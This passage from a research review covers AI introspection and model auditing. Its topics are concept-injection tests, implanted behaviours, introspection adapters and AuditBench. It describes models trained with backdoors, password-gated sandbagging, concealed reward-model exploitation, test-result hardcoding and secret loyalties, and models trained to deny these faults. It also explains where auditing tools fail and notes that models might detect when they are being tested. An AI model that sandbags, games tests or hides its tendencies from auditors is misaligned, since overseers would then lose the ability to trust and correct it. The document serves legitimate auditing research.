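| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0 | 10.9 | 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.8 |

Gemma gave no false reports of injection on normal trials and detected some injections, as Claude did in Lindsey's experiments. But it reported an injection more than four times as often when the researchers had only changed the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B matched Lindsey's pattern more clearly, but they also falsely reported injections when the prompt had been manipulated.

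In the other version, the model could also answer that someone had manipulated the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B performed near chance, and Qwen3 32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. Llama did slightly better with a conversational wording of the question, reporting an injection on 40.2% of injected trials and 17.3% of manipulated prompts. But it attributed 37.6% of the injected trials to a manipulated prompt, and the results varied widely by concept.

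The comparison with Lindsey is less direct because the best injection layers differed. Singh and colleagues searched for the layer at which each model detected injections most accurately, and the best layers were all among the first eight. For Llama 3.1 70B, it was layer 2 in a search that ran to layer 79. Lindsey's best layer was two thirds of the way through the model. A vector added near the start passes through almost every layer, much as the text does, so it may be harder for a model to distinguish from text than one added late. An experiment comparing manipulated prompts with late injections would test this.

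Another experiment also suggests that models can't tell what kind of tampering they are reporting. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues sometimes told Qwen2.5-Coder, falsely, that they had fine-tuned its weights towards a concept, and it detected "fine-tuning" about as well as it detected injection. However, *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, which Zou, Sun and colleagues published in September 2026, partly answers Singh. The researchers asked models to name which of ten tokens in a prompt carried the injection. When they put the concept word itself at one of the ten positions and injected nothing, the models did not reliably pick out that position. A single word is a much milder manipulation than a passage about obsession, but the result shows that a word in the text doesn't have the same effect as its vector.

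The two papers also disagree about what detecting an anomaly would prove. Singh and colleagues reserve "introspection" for a model that represents its own states as states. Their example is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The report would be accurate and would depend on the internal state, but nothing in the rule would monitor the state as such. Even a model that passed their three-way test might work this way. Zou and colleagues reply that, under Lindsey's criteria, detecting an internal change is introspective access if the report depends on the change, does so through an internal route, and is more than a direct translation of the change into an answer.

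A funder can set the definition aside and ask what the report is useful for. An auditor can read the prompt and tell that it is strange without the model's help. If the model gives the same report for a strange prompt and a strange internal state, the report is most useful when the prompt looks normal, because the auditor can then rule out the prompt as the cause.

### Tests that a model can pass by reading the text

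Singh and colleagues raise a more damaging objection to a different kind of test that involves no injection. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) took sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", some of which describe wrongdoing. They trained a probe to find the direction in a model's activations that separates right from wrong, and labelled each sentence by how far its activations pointed along that direction. After seeing some labelled examples, the model labelled new sentences well, which Ji-An and colleagues took as evidence that it could monitor its own activations.

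But a sentence whose activations point towards "wrong" usually describes something wrong, so the model could infer the label from the sentence itself. Singh and colleagues shuffled the right-and-wrong labels before training the probe. The probe then found an arbitrary direction, with no meaning that a reader could guess, and a model that could read its activations should still have been able to report on it. Accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the more common label. Ji-An and colleagues had also used labels from directions along which the activations vary most. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers to predict these labels from the model's word representations before the first layer had processed them, and the classifiers matched or beat the model.

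The same thing happened in a test by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), in which a model predicts how strongly it holds a remembered fact against a false claim in the prompt, choosing from three possible labels. Llama 3 70B was correct 46% of the time for the remembered fact and 54% for the false claim. A classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", did slightly better, at 50% and 55%.

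These controls show that introspection isn't needed to explain the original results, though it might be for another version of the tests. Concept injection avoids this problem because the text is identical whether or not the researcher adds a vector, so intervention is worth the extra work in any study of self-report. A study without it needs a baseline that uses only the text, which takes very little compute compared with running the model.

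### What happens inside the models

Macar and colleagues traced the detection of injected concepts in Gemma to a circuit, using transcoders, which are separately trained networks that imitate part of a model's computation using more interpretable features. Early "evidence carrier" features respond to the injected vector and suppress later "gate" features, which push the model towards its default answer, "No". Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these act on a common set of gates. The model names the concept through a largely separate mechanism in later layers, which agrees with what Lederman and Mahowald inferred from behaviour alone.

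This circuit also helps to reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. Models detect some concepts much more easily than others, so the mechanism must be sensitive to content, yet their wrong guesses don't depend on it. If many different carriers switch off the same gates, the gates signal that something happened but lose most of the information about what it was.

Zou and colleagues avoided relying on transcoders, because a network trained to imitate the model may not compute things the way the model does. They worked with the model's own attention heads, which move information from one token to another. Gemma 3 12B named the right position in 66.0% of injected trials, Qwen3 4B in 54.5% and Llama 3.1 8B in 44.3%, where chance is 10%. The 100 test concepts were drawn from the 300 that each model had located best in a trial run. The scores also depended heavily on how the positions were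 labelled. When the researchers numbered the positions in shuffled order, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13.3% of trials without an injection.

Two groups of attention heads were mostly responsible for the reports. A set of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers influences whether the model reports a position at all, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer influence which position it names. To check this, the researchers ran the models on text without an injection, but replaced the gate heads' outputs with those recorded for an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs with those recorded for an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%. Detecting a change and locating it thus depend on different parts of the network in three families of model.

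#### Why models deny what they detect

Evidence of an injection is often stronger inside a model than in its answer. Lederman and Mahowald, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, used the logit lens, which turns activations from an intermediate layer into word probabilities as though the model stopped there. After an injection in Qwen2.5-Coder, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62, then fell steeply in the last two or three layers. In the two large models, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, even when the final answer was no.

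Training to be a well-behaved assistant may explain some of this suppression. Macar and colleagues removed from Gemma's activations the direction that makes it refuse requests. If r is that direction, scaled to length 1, the operation is

h′ = h − (h·r) r

At a fairly low injection strength, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, false alarms from 0% to 7.3%, and detection with correct naming from 4.6% to 24.1%. Denials also became more informative. A "no" multiplied the odds of an injection by 0.89 (89.2/100) before the change and by 0.39 (36.2/92.7) after it. Separately, the researchers trained a single vector of constants to add to the model, which improved detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without meaningfully increasing false alarms.

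The same training also seems to create the ability. Before it, the base version of Gemma claimed an injection in 42.3% of trials without one, and no more often in trials with one. Macar and colleagues also tested public snapshots of OLMo 3.1 32B from successive stages of training. The detection rate minus the false-alarm rate was −11.5 percentage points after the stage in which the model imitates sample answers. It was +9.8 points after direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to train the model to favour the one people prefer. When the researchers ran that stage with the preferences reversed, the difference was −21.8 points.

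No one designed preference training to teach a model about its own activations, and it is unclear why it does. A developer can therefore accidentally change a model's ability to report on them. A good score for one release is weak evidence about the next release's self-reports, even if both share a pretrained model.

### How far the tests reach

Lindsey's figures cover nine public Claude models, from Claude 3 to Opus 4.1. He ran the experiments before Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 and stronger models such as Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. The two strongest models he tested did best, which suggests that later ones might do better. But among the others, performance was not closely related to capability, and he could not separate the effect of pretraining from that of later training.

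The replications cannot fill the gap, because they all use open models. The largest are Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B, and the most detailed study of attention heads covers models only up to 12 billion parameters. Results also transfer poorly between these models. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues averaged the accuracy scores for injected and normal trials. Their document about introspection raised this average from about 50% to 69.6% in Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, and Qwen2.5 72B reached 88.6% with the same document. In Llama 3.3 70B, the document lowered it from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is below chance. The Coder model's best result, 84%, came from a vague question about whether some concept seemed salient, padded with filler text.

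Testing a new model with only one prompt can therefore miss an ability that another prompt would bring out. Singh and colleagues note that they could not rerun Lindsey's test on the models he used, because nobody outside Anthropic has the necessary access. Grants to independent groups will produce results only on open models unless the developer of a closed model agrees to run the test or give access to activations.

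### What the experiments mean for a budget

Concept injection requires concept vectors, so here introspection research depended directly on interpretability, though only on simple methods. Lindsey needed activations from a few dozen short prompts, a subtraction and a way to add the result back into the model. He did not need a sparse autoencoder or an account of the model's circuits. In terms of V(s, m), the first small amount of m raised the value of s above zero, and further work on better vectors would probably raise it much less.

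Researchers used deeper interpretability tools afterwards, to explain the reports. Circuit analysis showed that detection is more than a push towards answering "yes", which a funder would want to know before paying for work that builds on it. The largest improvements in detection came from other methods: removing the refusal direction, training a vector of constants, and changing the prompt. Removing the refusal direction takes about as much interpretability work as making a concept vector.

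According to Singh and colleagues, Rivera and Africa (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B to detect steering in 95.5% of cases with no false alarms. Concept vectors suit this training because researchers can inject as many as they like. Singh and colleagues caution that such training may install a mechanism specific to this task. A grant for this training should therefore also pay for tests on states that differ from the training examples, such as an injected intention or a state that arises without any injection.

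So far the experiments give little support for replacing interpretability tools that read the content of activations. A model that detects a disturbance and then guesses "apple" could help to decide which conversations to investigate, but someone would still have to examine the activations to find out what was in them. Even for choosing conversations, reading the middle layers could work better than asking the model, because the logit lens found a stronger signal there than the model expressed.

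Injection experiments can also help auditors check their own methods. Auditors steer models to test them, as Anthropic did when it subtracted the vector for awareness of being evaluated from Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that can detect steering might infer from it that someone is testing it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues warn against assuming that models do not notice such changes. A developer could check by running the injection test with the same vectors, layers and strengths that its auditors use. This would take little extra work once the vectors exist, and it would be worth doing even for a funder who does not expect introspection to help us understand models.

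## Can reports be checked without reading activations? Models with implanted behaviours

In concept injection, researchers know the right answer because they changed the model's activations themselves. They can also create a known answer by deliberately training a habit, called an implanted behaviour, into the model. For example, they fine-tune a model until it tends to play down safety risks, then ask whether it has any unusual tendencies. Because they chose the training, they can score the reply without reading activations.

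Implanted behaviours provide a ground truth closer to what auditors care about. Auditors worry mostly about lasting tendencies, whereas injection experiments have mostly tested single concepts. Implanted behaviours also weaken the argument that only interpretability can validate self-report. If they are enough to test a model's reports, a funder could pay for introspection research without first paying for better interpretability tools. But researchers know only about the behaviours they implanted, and auditors are looking for behaviours that nobody knows about.

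### Reporting preferences learned from examples

Betley and colleagues published an early version of the method in January 2025. They fine-tuned models on examples of a broad tendency, such as taking or avoiding risks, and then asked the models about it. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), which built on this work, reports that the models described their new tendencies with significant accuracy. The models could not have copied their answers, because the training data contained no sentence such as "GPT-4o is risk-seeking" and the prompt gave no hints.

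A model that only has to say whether it likes risk may be right by luck, so Plunkett and colleagues asked for numbers. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with its own kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. Every option had five attributes, and for each character the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and 100. The character picked the option with the higher total

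U(x) = ω₁x₁ + ω₂x₂ + ω₃x₃ + ω₄x₄ + ω₅x₅

where xᵢ is the option's value on attribute i and ωᵢ is the weight. Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, so common sense about home buyers was no help.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights behind those choices. They used thousands of the models' new choices to estimate the weights the models had learned, and asked the models in separate conversations to state their weights. In a second round, they fine-tuned the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The table gives correlations, where 1 would be a perfect match.

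| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights used in choices and weights assigned by the researchers | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported weights and weights used, before report training | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reported weights and weights used, after report training | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Original model's reports and the fine-tuned model's weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |

The last row shows that a model without the implanted preferences could not guess them. The fine-tuned models must therefore have learned something about their own preferences from examples of choices alone.

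Plunkett and colleagues also tested preferences that nobody had implanted. They estimated the models' existing weights from choices involving 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing between cereals. Report training had covered only implanted preferences, but it raised the correlation between reported and estimated weights for the existing ones from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. This is direct evidence that training on implanted traits can improve reports on natural ones. However, existing preferences probably follow common sense, so a model could do fairly well by guessing what people usually want. Part of the gain may come from learning to express such guesses on the right scale. Both sets of preferences also concerned the same kind of decision, and Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the training helps with other internal processes.

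*Can LLMs Introspect?* calls this the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind but questions whether it shows a model monitoring itself. Fine-tuning could have stored a fact about Macbeth's tastes alongside the tastes themselves, and the model may be retrieving that fact. Plunkett and colleagues accept this possibility. An outsider who can sample the model's choices can also recover the weights, as the researchers did, so the experiment does not show that the model has access to them that such an observer lacks. Whether a report comes from a stored fact matters to an auditor mainly if the fact can go out of date, for example if later training changes the behaviour but not the stored description.

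### Accurate choices with inaccurate reports

A model can learn a preference without being able to report it. Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment on open models without training them to report their preferences. Qwen3 models of every size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters learned to choose correctly, but only the largest began to report its learned preferences. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models' reports ended up correlating negatively with their choices, and the researchers could not explain why.

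After the training settings for the largest model were tuned, its choices at step 1,000 already correlated at 0.82 with the assigned weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its own choices. By step 3,000, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. An auditor who tested only the decisions of the two versions would see a modest difference and miss that the model's reports about itself had gone from nearly worthless to good.

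A model's ability to report an implanted preference seems to depend on where the preference sits in the network. The 14-billion-parameter model reported its preference poorly when the researchers trained all 40 of its layers, but much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a preference has to sit early enough in the network for the later layers to put it into words. If so, whether a model can report a habit might depend on the training method that produced it.

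These models also let the researchers test their proposed sign of faithful reporting, the overlap between the components behind a model's choices and those behind its reports. They made 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, but only one model in each pair reported accurately. The overlap averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, on a similarity scale where 1 would mean identical patterns. The two groups' scores were not separate enough to classify a single model reliably. Researchers can validate such a measure only where they know the right answer, as Atkinson and colleagues point out, so interpretability research needs implanted behaviours too.

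### One adapter for hundreds of models

Plunkett and colleagues had to train each model to report on itself. It takes less work to train one add-on that makes many models describe themselves, including models whose behaviours the auditor doesn't know. The add-on is a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights. If W is one of a model's weight matrices, the adapter changes it to W + PQ, where P and Q are narrow matrices with far fewer numbers than W. Training adjusts only P and Q, and researchers can combine two adapters by adding both products to W.

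Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, drew a useful consequence from this. Let M be the original model, Δ an adapter that gives it a habit, and A an adapter that makes models describe their habits. The order of addition makes no difference:

(M + Δ) + A = (M + A) + Δ

This network can be seen either as a model with a habit and an add-on that lets it describe itself, or as an interpreter, M + A, that describes whatever change researchers make to its weights. The overlap between introspection and interpretability therefore extends from activations to weights.

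The method of Goel and colleagues worked for narrow changes but did not carry over to unfamiliar behaviours. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, extended it with larger models, more varied training and a stage that penalises false reports. Of these changes, they found model size the most important. Their main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, from which they made 682 fine-tuned models with known behaviours:

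| Category | Models | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools in any context |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds made-up times |
| Backdoors | 100 | Introduces errors only when asked to fix spelling |
| Rules of thumb | 98 | Always chooses the cheapest home |
| Harmful roles | 100 | Plays down fire risks |
| Benign roles | 100 | Acts as a safety-minded medical expert |
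| Harmful habits among distractors | 56 | Builds unhealthy dependence in users |
| Deliberate underperformance | 28 | Answers maths questions correctly only with a password |

No adapter in the main tests was trained on all eight categories. Most results come from one trained on six, all but the last two in the table. The underperformance test used one trained on seven, all but the benign roles.

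For most categories, the researchers told a model in its system prompt to behave in a certain way, kept the replies that an AI judge found to show the behaviour, and fine-tuned a copy on them without the instruction. Each copy had a known description, such as "I downplay fire risks to cause harm". They then trained the shared adapter on general questions, for example whether the model has unusual characteristics. In each training step, they combined the adapter with a sample of the copies and made the right description of each copy more likely:

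loss = −average of log p(description of behaviour i | question; M + Δᵢ + A)

The adapter A is the same for every copy, so it cannot memorise one answer and has to make each model describe its own changes. The researchers also removed easy clues by rewriting replies that stated a rule of thumb outright and, for the backdoors, adding examples in which a different trigger led to a normal reply.

At this stage, the adapter could still produce a plausible description of a behaviour that the model didn't have. The researchers had kept a tenth of the behaviours out of the first stage. They now used the adapter on those models and had an AI judge score its descriptions from 1 to 10. They paired good descriptions, with scores of at least 7, with ones that scored at least 2 points lower, and also paired true descriptions with descriptions of unrelated behaviours. Direct preference optimisation then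 trained the adapter to favour the better description, y⁺, over the worse one, y⁻:

loss = −log σ(β[r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)])

Here r(y) is the change in the log probability of a description since the start of this stage, β sets the strength, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the better description becomes more probable relative to the worse one. This stage raised the rate of correct reports on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of model. But every model in training had something to report, so the adapter was never trained to answer that nothing was unusual.

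Shenoy and colleagues present the method as a way round the shortage of ground truth for introspection training. They needed neither concept vectors nor feature labels, but they did need access to the weights to attach the adapter. Some of the training models, particularly those with rare quirks, never showed their intended behaviour when tested, and the researchers kept them because removing them made little difference. The labels therefore describe what the researchers tried to teach, and confirming that a model learned it requires testing its behaviour.

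### What transferred

The adapters worked well on new behaviours of the same kinds as in training if the model was large enough. The adapter for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 gave correct descriptions in 77.3% of cases, compared with 37.7% for the 0.6-billion-parameter version. Without an adapter, models of every size stayed below 10%.

AuditBench was a harder test. Its 56 models have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly promoting one country's interests, and were trained to deny them. With the adapter, 50 of the 56 described their behaviour correctly at least once, and an AI investigator that could use the adapter identified the behaviour in 59% of attempts, more than with any earlier tool. A model counted towards the 50 even if most of its other answers were wrong, so the figure doesn't show whether an auditor would recognise the correct one. Shenoy and colleagues also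 found that the adapter gave useful signals for most of a small group of models that had undergone covert malicious fine-tuning.

The adapter did worse at explaining why a model behaves as it does. The researchers tested it on an open model trained, like the misaligned Claude Haiku 3.5 in the autoencoder audit, to exploit the biases of its reward model and to conceal this. When asked 100 general questions, the model admitted 16 of 52 biases with the adapter and 2 without it. One of the 16 was a bias that the model had picked up by generalising from its training. The adapter had learned to name one behaviour per model, so 16 admissions were more than its training required. But the model never said that it was trying to score well with its reward model, which was the goal behind all the biases, so an auditor who saw only the 16 would still have to work out what they had in common.

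The adapter provides only weak evidence of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The UK AI Security Institute had trained two models to sandbag in a game between teams, and ten detection methods had failed to identify them reliably. With the adapter, the models claimed some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that do not sandbag. One such claim therefore roughly doubles the odds that a model is sandbagging, since 33.0/15.8 is about 2.1. An auditor who had put the chance of sandbagging at 10% would raise it to about 19%. Each further claim from the same model would add less evidence, because its answers are not independent.

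The content of the reports was mostly wrong too. The models tended to say that they would fail on some subject unless the user supplied a password. The adapter's training examples followed that pattern, but these models did not behave that way. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the models might share some unrelated feature with the training examples that triggers these claims, and they had no harmless Llama models as controls. With only two sandbagging models and a limited comparison group, the evidence that the adapter detected sandbagging is suggestive at best.

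### When the behaviour was there from the start

In all these tests, the researchers trained the adapter on the original model and then applied it to models that had changed since. But a fault that arises during a developer's ordinary training might already be in the original. To imitate this, Shenoy and colleagues treated each of two AuditBench models as the original and trained an adapter on further copies of it. One model gave uniformly positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and the other cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. Neither adapter learned to report its model's behaviour.

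When the researchers added these behaviours after training the adapter, the models reported them in 22% and 26% of responses. When the behaviours were there from the beginning, the rates fell to 8% and 10%. Without an adapter, the rates were zero, even under persistent questioning. The researchers were surprised that the adapter worked at all on behaviours present from the beginning, since it might have treated them as normal.

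A drop is unsurprising, because the training examples reward only descriptions of the behaviour that makes one copy different from the others, not of what all the copies share. The adapter may therefore learn partly to describe differences from the original model. It can still describe the original to some extent, which is encouraging, but the test covered only two behaviours, used two categories of training models and left out the stage that penalises false reports. The behaviours were also still implanted, by earlier fine-tuning.

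### Confident reports of the wrong behaviour

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested introspection adapters on Qwen3 14B without reading activations. They used seven models with hidden behaviours and one control without them. They asked 100 questions five times each and counted a question as a success if any of the five answers named the behaviour. The adapter's scores ranged from 1.00, for a model that inserted French phrases into English replies when the prompt contained a French cue, to 0.00, for a model that switched entirely to French after a trigger.

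When the adapter failed, it often confidently described a behaviour that the model did not have. This happened in 59% of all responses across the eight settings, and in at least 99% in two of them. For the French-phrases behaviour, changing only the technical settings of the original fine-tuning took the adapter from near-perfect detection to almost none. This matters more than the average score, because an adapter that detects an implanted behaviour may miss the same behaviour acquired in a slightly different way.

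Kutsyk and Zieliński were promoting a rival method, and the 14-billion-parameter adapter they tested is much weaker than the 70-billion one behind the main published results. But the adapter may also have had an advantage. They infer from the released training script that two of its perfect scores may have been on behaviours it was trained on, although they could not confirm this.

Their own method uses each model's fine-tuning data to train a new adapter for that model. It computes a concept vector for the learned behaviour by contrasting those data with ordinary prompts, then trains the adapter to keep the activations close to that vector while the model describes itself. The method found some signal in every setting and cut the share of false reports from 59% to 29%. When the researchers replaced the vector with a random direction, the model stopped reporting the behaviour. So in this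 comparison, the more consistent way to get a self-report relied on both a simple interpretability method and access to the fine-tuning data.

False reports may mean that the adapter makes models more willing to confess in general. Shenoy and colleagues think it mostly draws out knowledge the model already has, because very small adapters also work. In Qwen3 14B, an adapter that changed one layer in the simplest way kept 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. Even without an adapter, the logit lens showed words related to one implanted habit in the model's middle layers. These words faded before the last layers, much as the signs of an injected concept do. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) similarly reports that a single steering vector can reproduce a fine-tuned model's awareness of its behaviour.

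A preliminary analysis on the forum LessWrong, *who does the confessing and will they confess to anything*, found that a steering vector could match the adapter's detection rate. It also found that the adapter nearly always produced a false report when the analysts wrote the opening of the model's reply, even if the opening was neutral. These early results suggest that an auditor should avoid leading questions and never treat a confession as enough evidence by itself.

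### From implanted faults to natural ones

The adapters are the best evidence so far that researchers can validate self-reports without interpretability. They produced correct descriptions of behaviours that were absent from the adapters' training, even in models trained to hide those behaviours. Researchers scored the descriptions against the models' known training and observed behaviour. This method can check reports of what a model tends to do, but researchers still need activations to check reports of what it is representing at a given moment or how it reached an answer.

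Emergent misalignment comes closest to a fault that nobody implanted directly. Models fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as wrong answers to trivia questions, sometimes become harmful much more broadly. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data known to cause this, then on data known to reverse it. The models' ratings of their own harmfulness were significantly higher when they were misaligned than before fine-tuning or after realignment. The change after realignment suggests that self-ratings do not simply go out of date when behaviour changes.

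Kutsyk and Zieliński found something similar with a model trained only to answer trivia questions falsely, which then also answered other kinds of direct questions falsely. With their method, an AI judge classed 420 of the model's 500 responses as correct descriptions of this general tendency. Independent raters accepted only about 30% of such broad descriptions across the study's tests, so the true number is probably much lower. The introspection adapter produced no correct descriptions. In both studies, the researchers knew which broad fault to expect and could ask about it or score for it, an advantage that an auditor facing an unknown fault would not have.

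Some of an adapter's reports can be tested without assuming anything about how the adapter transfers. If a model says that it plays down fire risks, an auditor can ask it about fires and see whether it does. A false report wastes only the time spent on the test, so the adapter can be used as a source of leads. Such tests don't work for claims about motives, or for behaviour that appears only when the model believes nobody is watching, but they cover much of what an auditor wants to know.

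The harder case is an audit in which no report leads anywhere. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 10% chance of a serious fault, tests every report and confirms none. If d is the chance that the method would have revealed the fault, and testing weeds out all the false reports, then

odds of a fault afterwards = prior odds × (1 − d)

With d at 50/56, the share of AuditBench models that gave a correct description at least once, the probability falls from 10% to about 1.2%. If d for natural faults is only 30%, an invented figure, it falls to about 7.2%. The first number would reassure a developer about releasing a model and the second would not. Even 50/56 is generous, because it assumes that the auditor picks out the correct description from all the others. The case for relying on self-report to clear a model therefore depends on d for natural faults, and implanted behaviours measure it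 only if several things are true:

- **Natural faults leave a similar trace in the weights.** Implanted behaviours come from short fine-tuning, often on no more than 10,000 examples, whereas a natural fault may develop over a long training run that teaches many things at once. AuditBench offers some support, because its makers used several training methods that the adapter had not encountered. The French-phrases result and the effect of layers on reports in Qwen3 both point the other way.

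- **The adapter can treat the fault as something new.** If the fault is already in the model on which the adapter learned, the two-behaviour test suggests that reports become much rarer. Developers could train the adapter on a snapshot from before a stage of training and apply it to the model afterwards, but a whole stage changes far more than an implanted habit does.

- **The fault resembles something in the adapter's training.** The sandbagging models described passwords because the training examples had passwords. Broader training helps less than one might hope. With Qwen3 14B, widening it from one category to five raised correct reports on AuditBench from 1.9% to 10.0%, and a further increase to seven brought no improvement.

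- **The model does not hide the fault in a new way.** AuditBench models had learned to deny their behaviours from examples that researchers wrote or selected. A model that conceals a goal for its own reasons might do so differently, and the adapter's success against the first kind of denial is weak evidence about the second.

Researchers could test these conditions on faults that nobody implanted and that people have already found by other means, such as the Russian replies from early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemma's misreading of code. A team could train an adapter without any example resembling the fault, apply it to the affected model, and count how often the reports mention the fault. It would also need to run the adapter on a version without the fault, since a report that appears equally often in both comes from the adapter rather than the fault. A few dozen such cases would give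 a first estimate of d for natural faults, although only for those that people had noticed.

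## Which methods find more hidden behaviour, and at what cost

The largest head-to-head comparison of auditing methods so far uses implanted faults, although known natural faults would make the fairest test. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, the same models on which Shenoy and colleagues tested their adapters, and had an AI investigator audit them with different tools. The models and the investigator stay the same, so differences in success come mostly from the tools.

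### How AuditBench works

Each model is a copy of Llama 3.3 70B that plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or hostility to AI regulation. The researchers trained four models for each behaviour, combining two ways of teaching it with two ways of teaching the model to hide it. Half of the models learned the behaviour from 3,000 conversations that showed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had behaved that way.

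At that point the models often confess. In a March 2026 blog post, Sheshadri and colleagues reported confession rates of about 9% for models taught by conversations and 51% for models taught by documents. To suppress the confessions, they used an automated questioner to extract them, had another model rewrite them as harmless replies, and fine-tuned the models on the rewritten versions. A stricter variant also used the original confessions as examples of what not to say. This brought the rates down to about 1% and 2%, so simply asking these models about themselves is nearly useless.

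The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always chat with the target and set the target's system prompt, and it usually gets one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it narrows its findings to at most ten guesses, and it succeeds if another model judges that any of them describes the hidden behaviour. It audits each target 16 times with each tool, so a tool's success rate is based on 896 runs.

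AuditBench's scoring is generous because the investigator gets ten guesses, nine of which can be wrong, and its instructions state that the model has an implanted behaviour. A real auditor doesn't know that and has to follow up every false lead. AuditBench measures how often a tool helps to find an existing fault, but not how often the tool would raise a false alarm about a model with no fault.

### What the tools added to chat

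With chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. Behaviours such as flattery and self-promotion show up in ordinary replies, so the investigator could find them without a confession. The three best black-box tools raised the rate to 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%.

The most successful tools change how the auditor prompts the model. An auditor can write the opening words of the model's reply, remove the chat format so that the model continues a text, or make the model write the user's next message. A model that has learned to hide something when writing as the assistant may still reveal it when writing as a user. The strongest versions use a second AI model to write 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and give the auditor all the results.

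Chat rarely uncovers a model's habit of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, because the model behaves normally until a user claims to work at Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped either. But when the target model wrote user messages, it invented users who said they came from Anthropic. The investigator then tested messages from such users and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on a model trained on documents and in all 16 runs on one trained on conversations.

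The white-box tools were steering, lists of active sparse-autoencoder features, the logit lens and activation oracles. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models, but made little difference or lowered it on others. They helped mainly on models trained on documents. On models trained on conversations and given the stricter training against confession, investigators with extra tools often did worse than those using chat alone.

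Results also varied widely between white-box tools. For one model that opposed AI regulation, chat alone failed in all 16 runs. Autoencoder features led to 3 successes, steering to 5 and activation oracles to 14, while the tool that writes user messages succeeded every time. The researchers had tuned their tools on this model and 11 others, all with the milder training against confession, so the tools may perform better on these models than on new ones. Sheshadri and colleagues also point to earlier work in which simple interpretability techniques easily recovered the content of the documents used to train some models, but faults that develop gradually may leave fainter traces.

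### Why good evidence may not help the investigator

The researchers also tested the tools without an investigator. They ran each tool on fixed prompts, gave all the output to Haiku 4.5 at once and asked for ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. Separately, a judge that knew the behaviour rated whether each piece of output pointed towards it. Some tools did well on these tests but did not improve the investigator's success rate, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap.

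This is partly because the investigator used its tools badly. It typically had the target write user messages only 5 to 10 times before going back to chatting, even when instructed to use the tool often. When it could write the opening of the target's reply, it often chose words the target would probably have produced anyway. Leaving the prompts to a second model helped because the investigator no longer had to think of good ones.

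Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator also spent time pursuing these. Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool that holds long conversations with a model, helped the investigator find behaviours that develop over several turns, which it would otherwise have missed. But it relied on the transcripts so much that it overlooked behaviours it would have found by chatting with the model, and its overall success rate stayed about the same.

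It is also easier to recognise evidence for a known answer than to work out the answer from the evidence. For the model that cheated on programming problems, the autoencoder listed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Anyone who knew the answer would have seen the connection, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding.

The researchers expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve. A more capable investigator, or a human expert, might learn more from the same feature lists. White-box tools may therefore be more useful than their scores suggest, although the low scores are still a reason for caution about giving them to an agent like this one.

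### How far ahead the adapters are

Shenoy and colleagues gave the same kind of investigator an introspection adapter. It succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. The adapter also needs the model's weights, but Shenoy and colleagues did not count it as a white-box tool. AuditBench now gives 58.0% for its best tool, which does not match their 53%. Taken at face value, the newer figure cuts the adapter's lead from six points to one.

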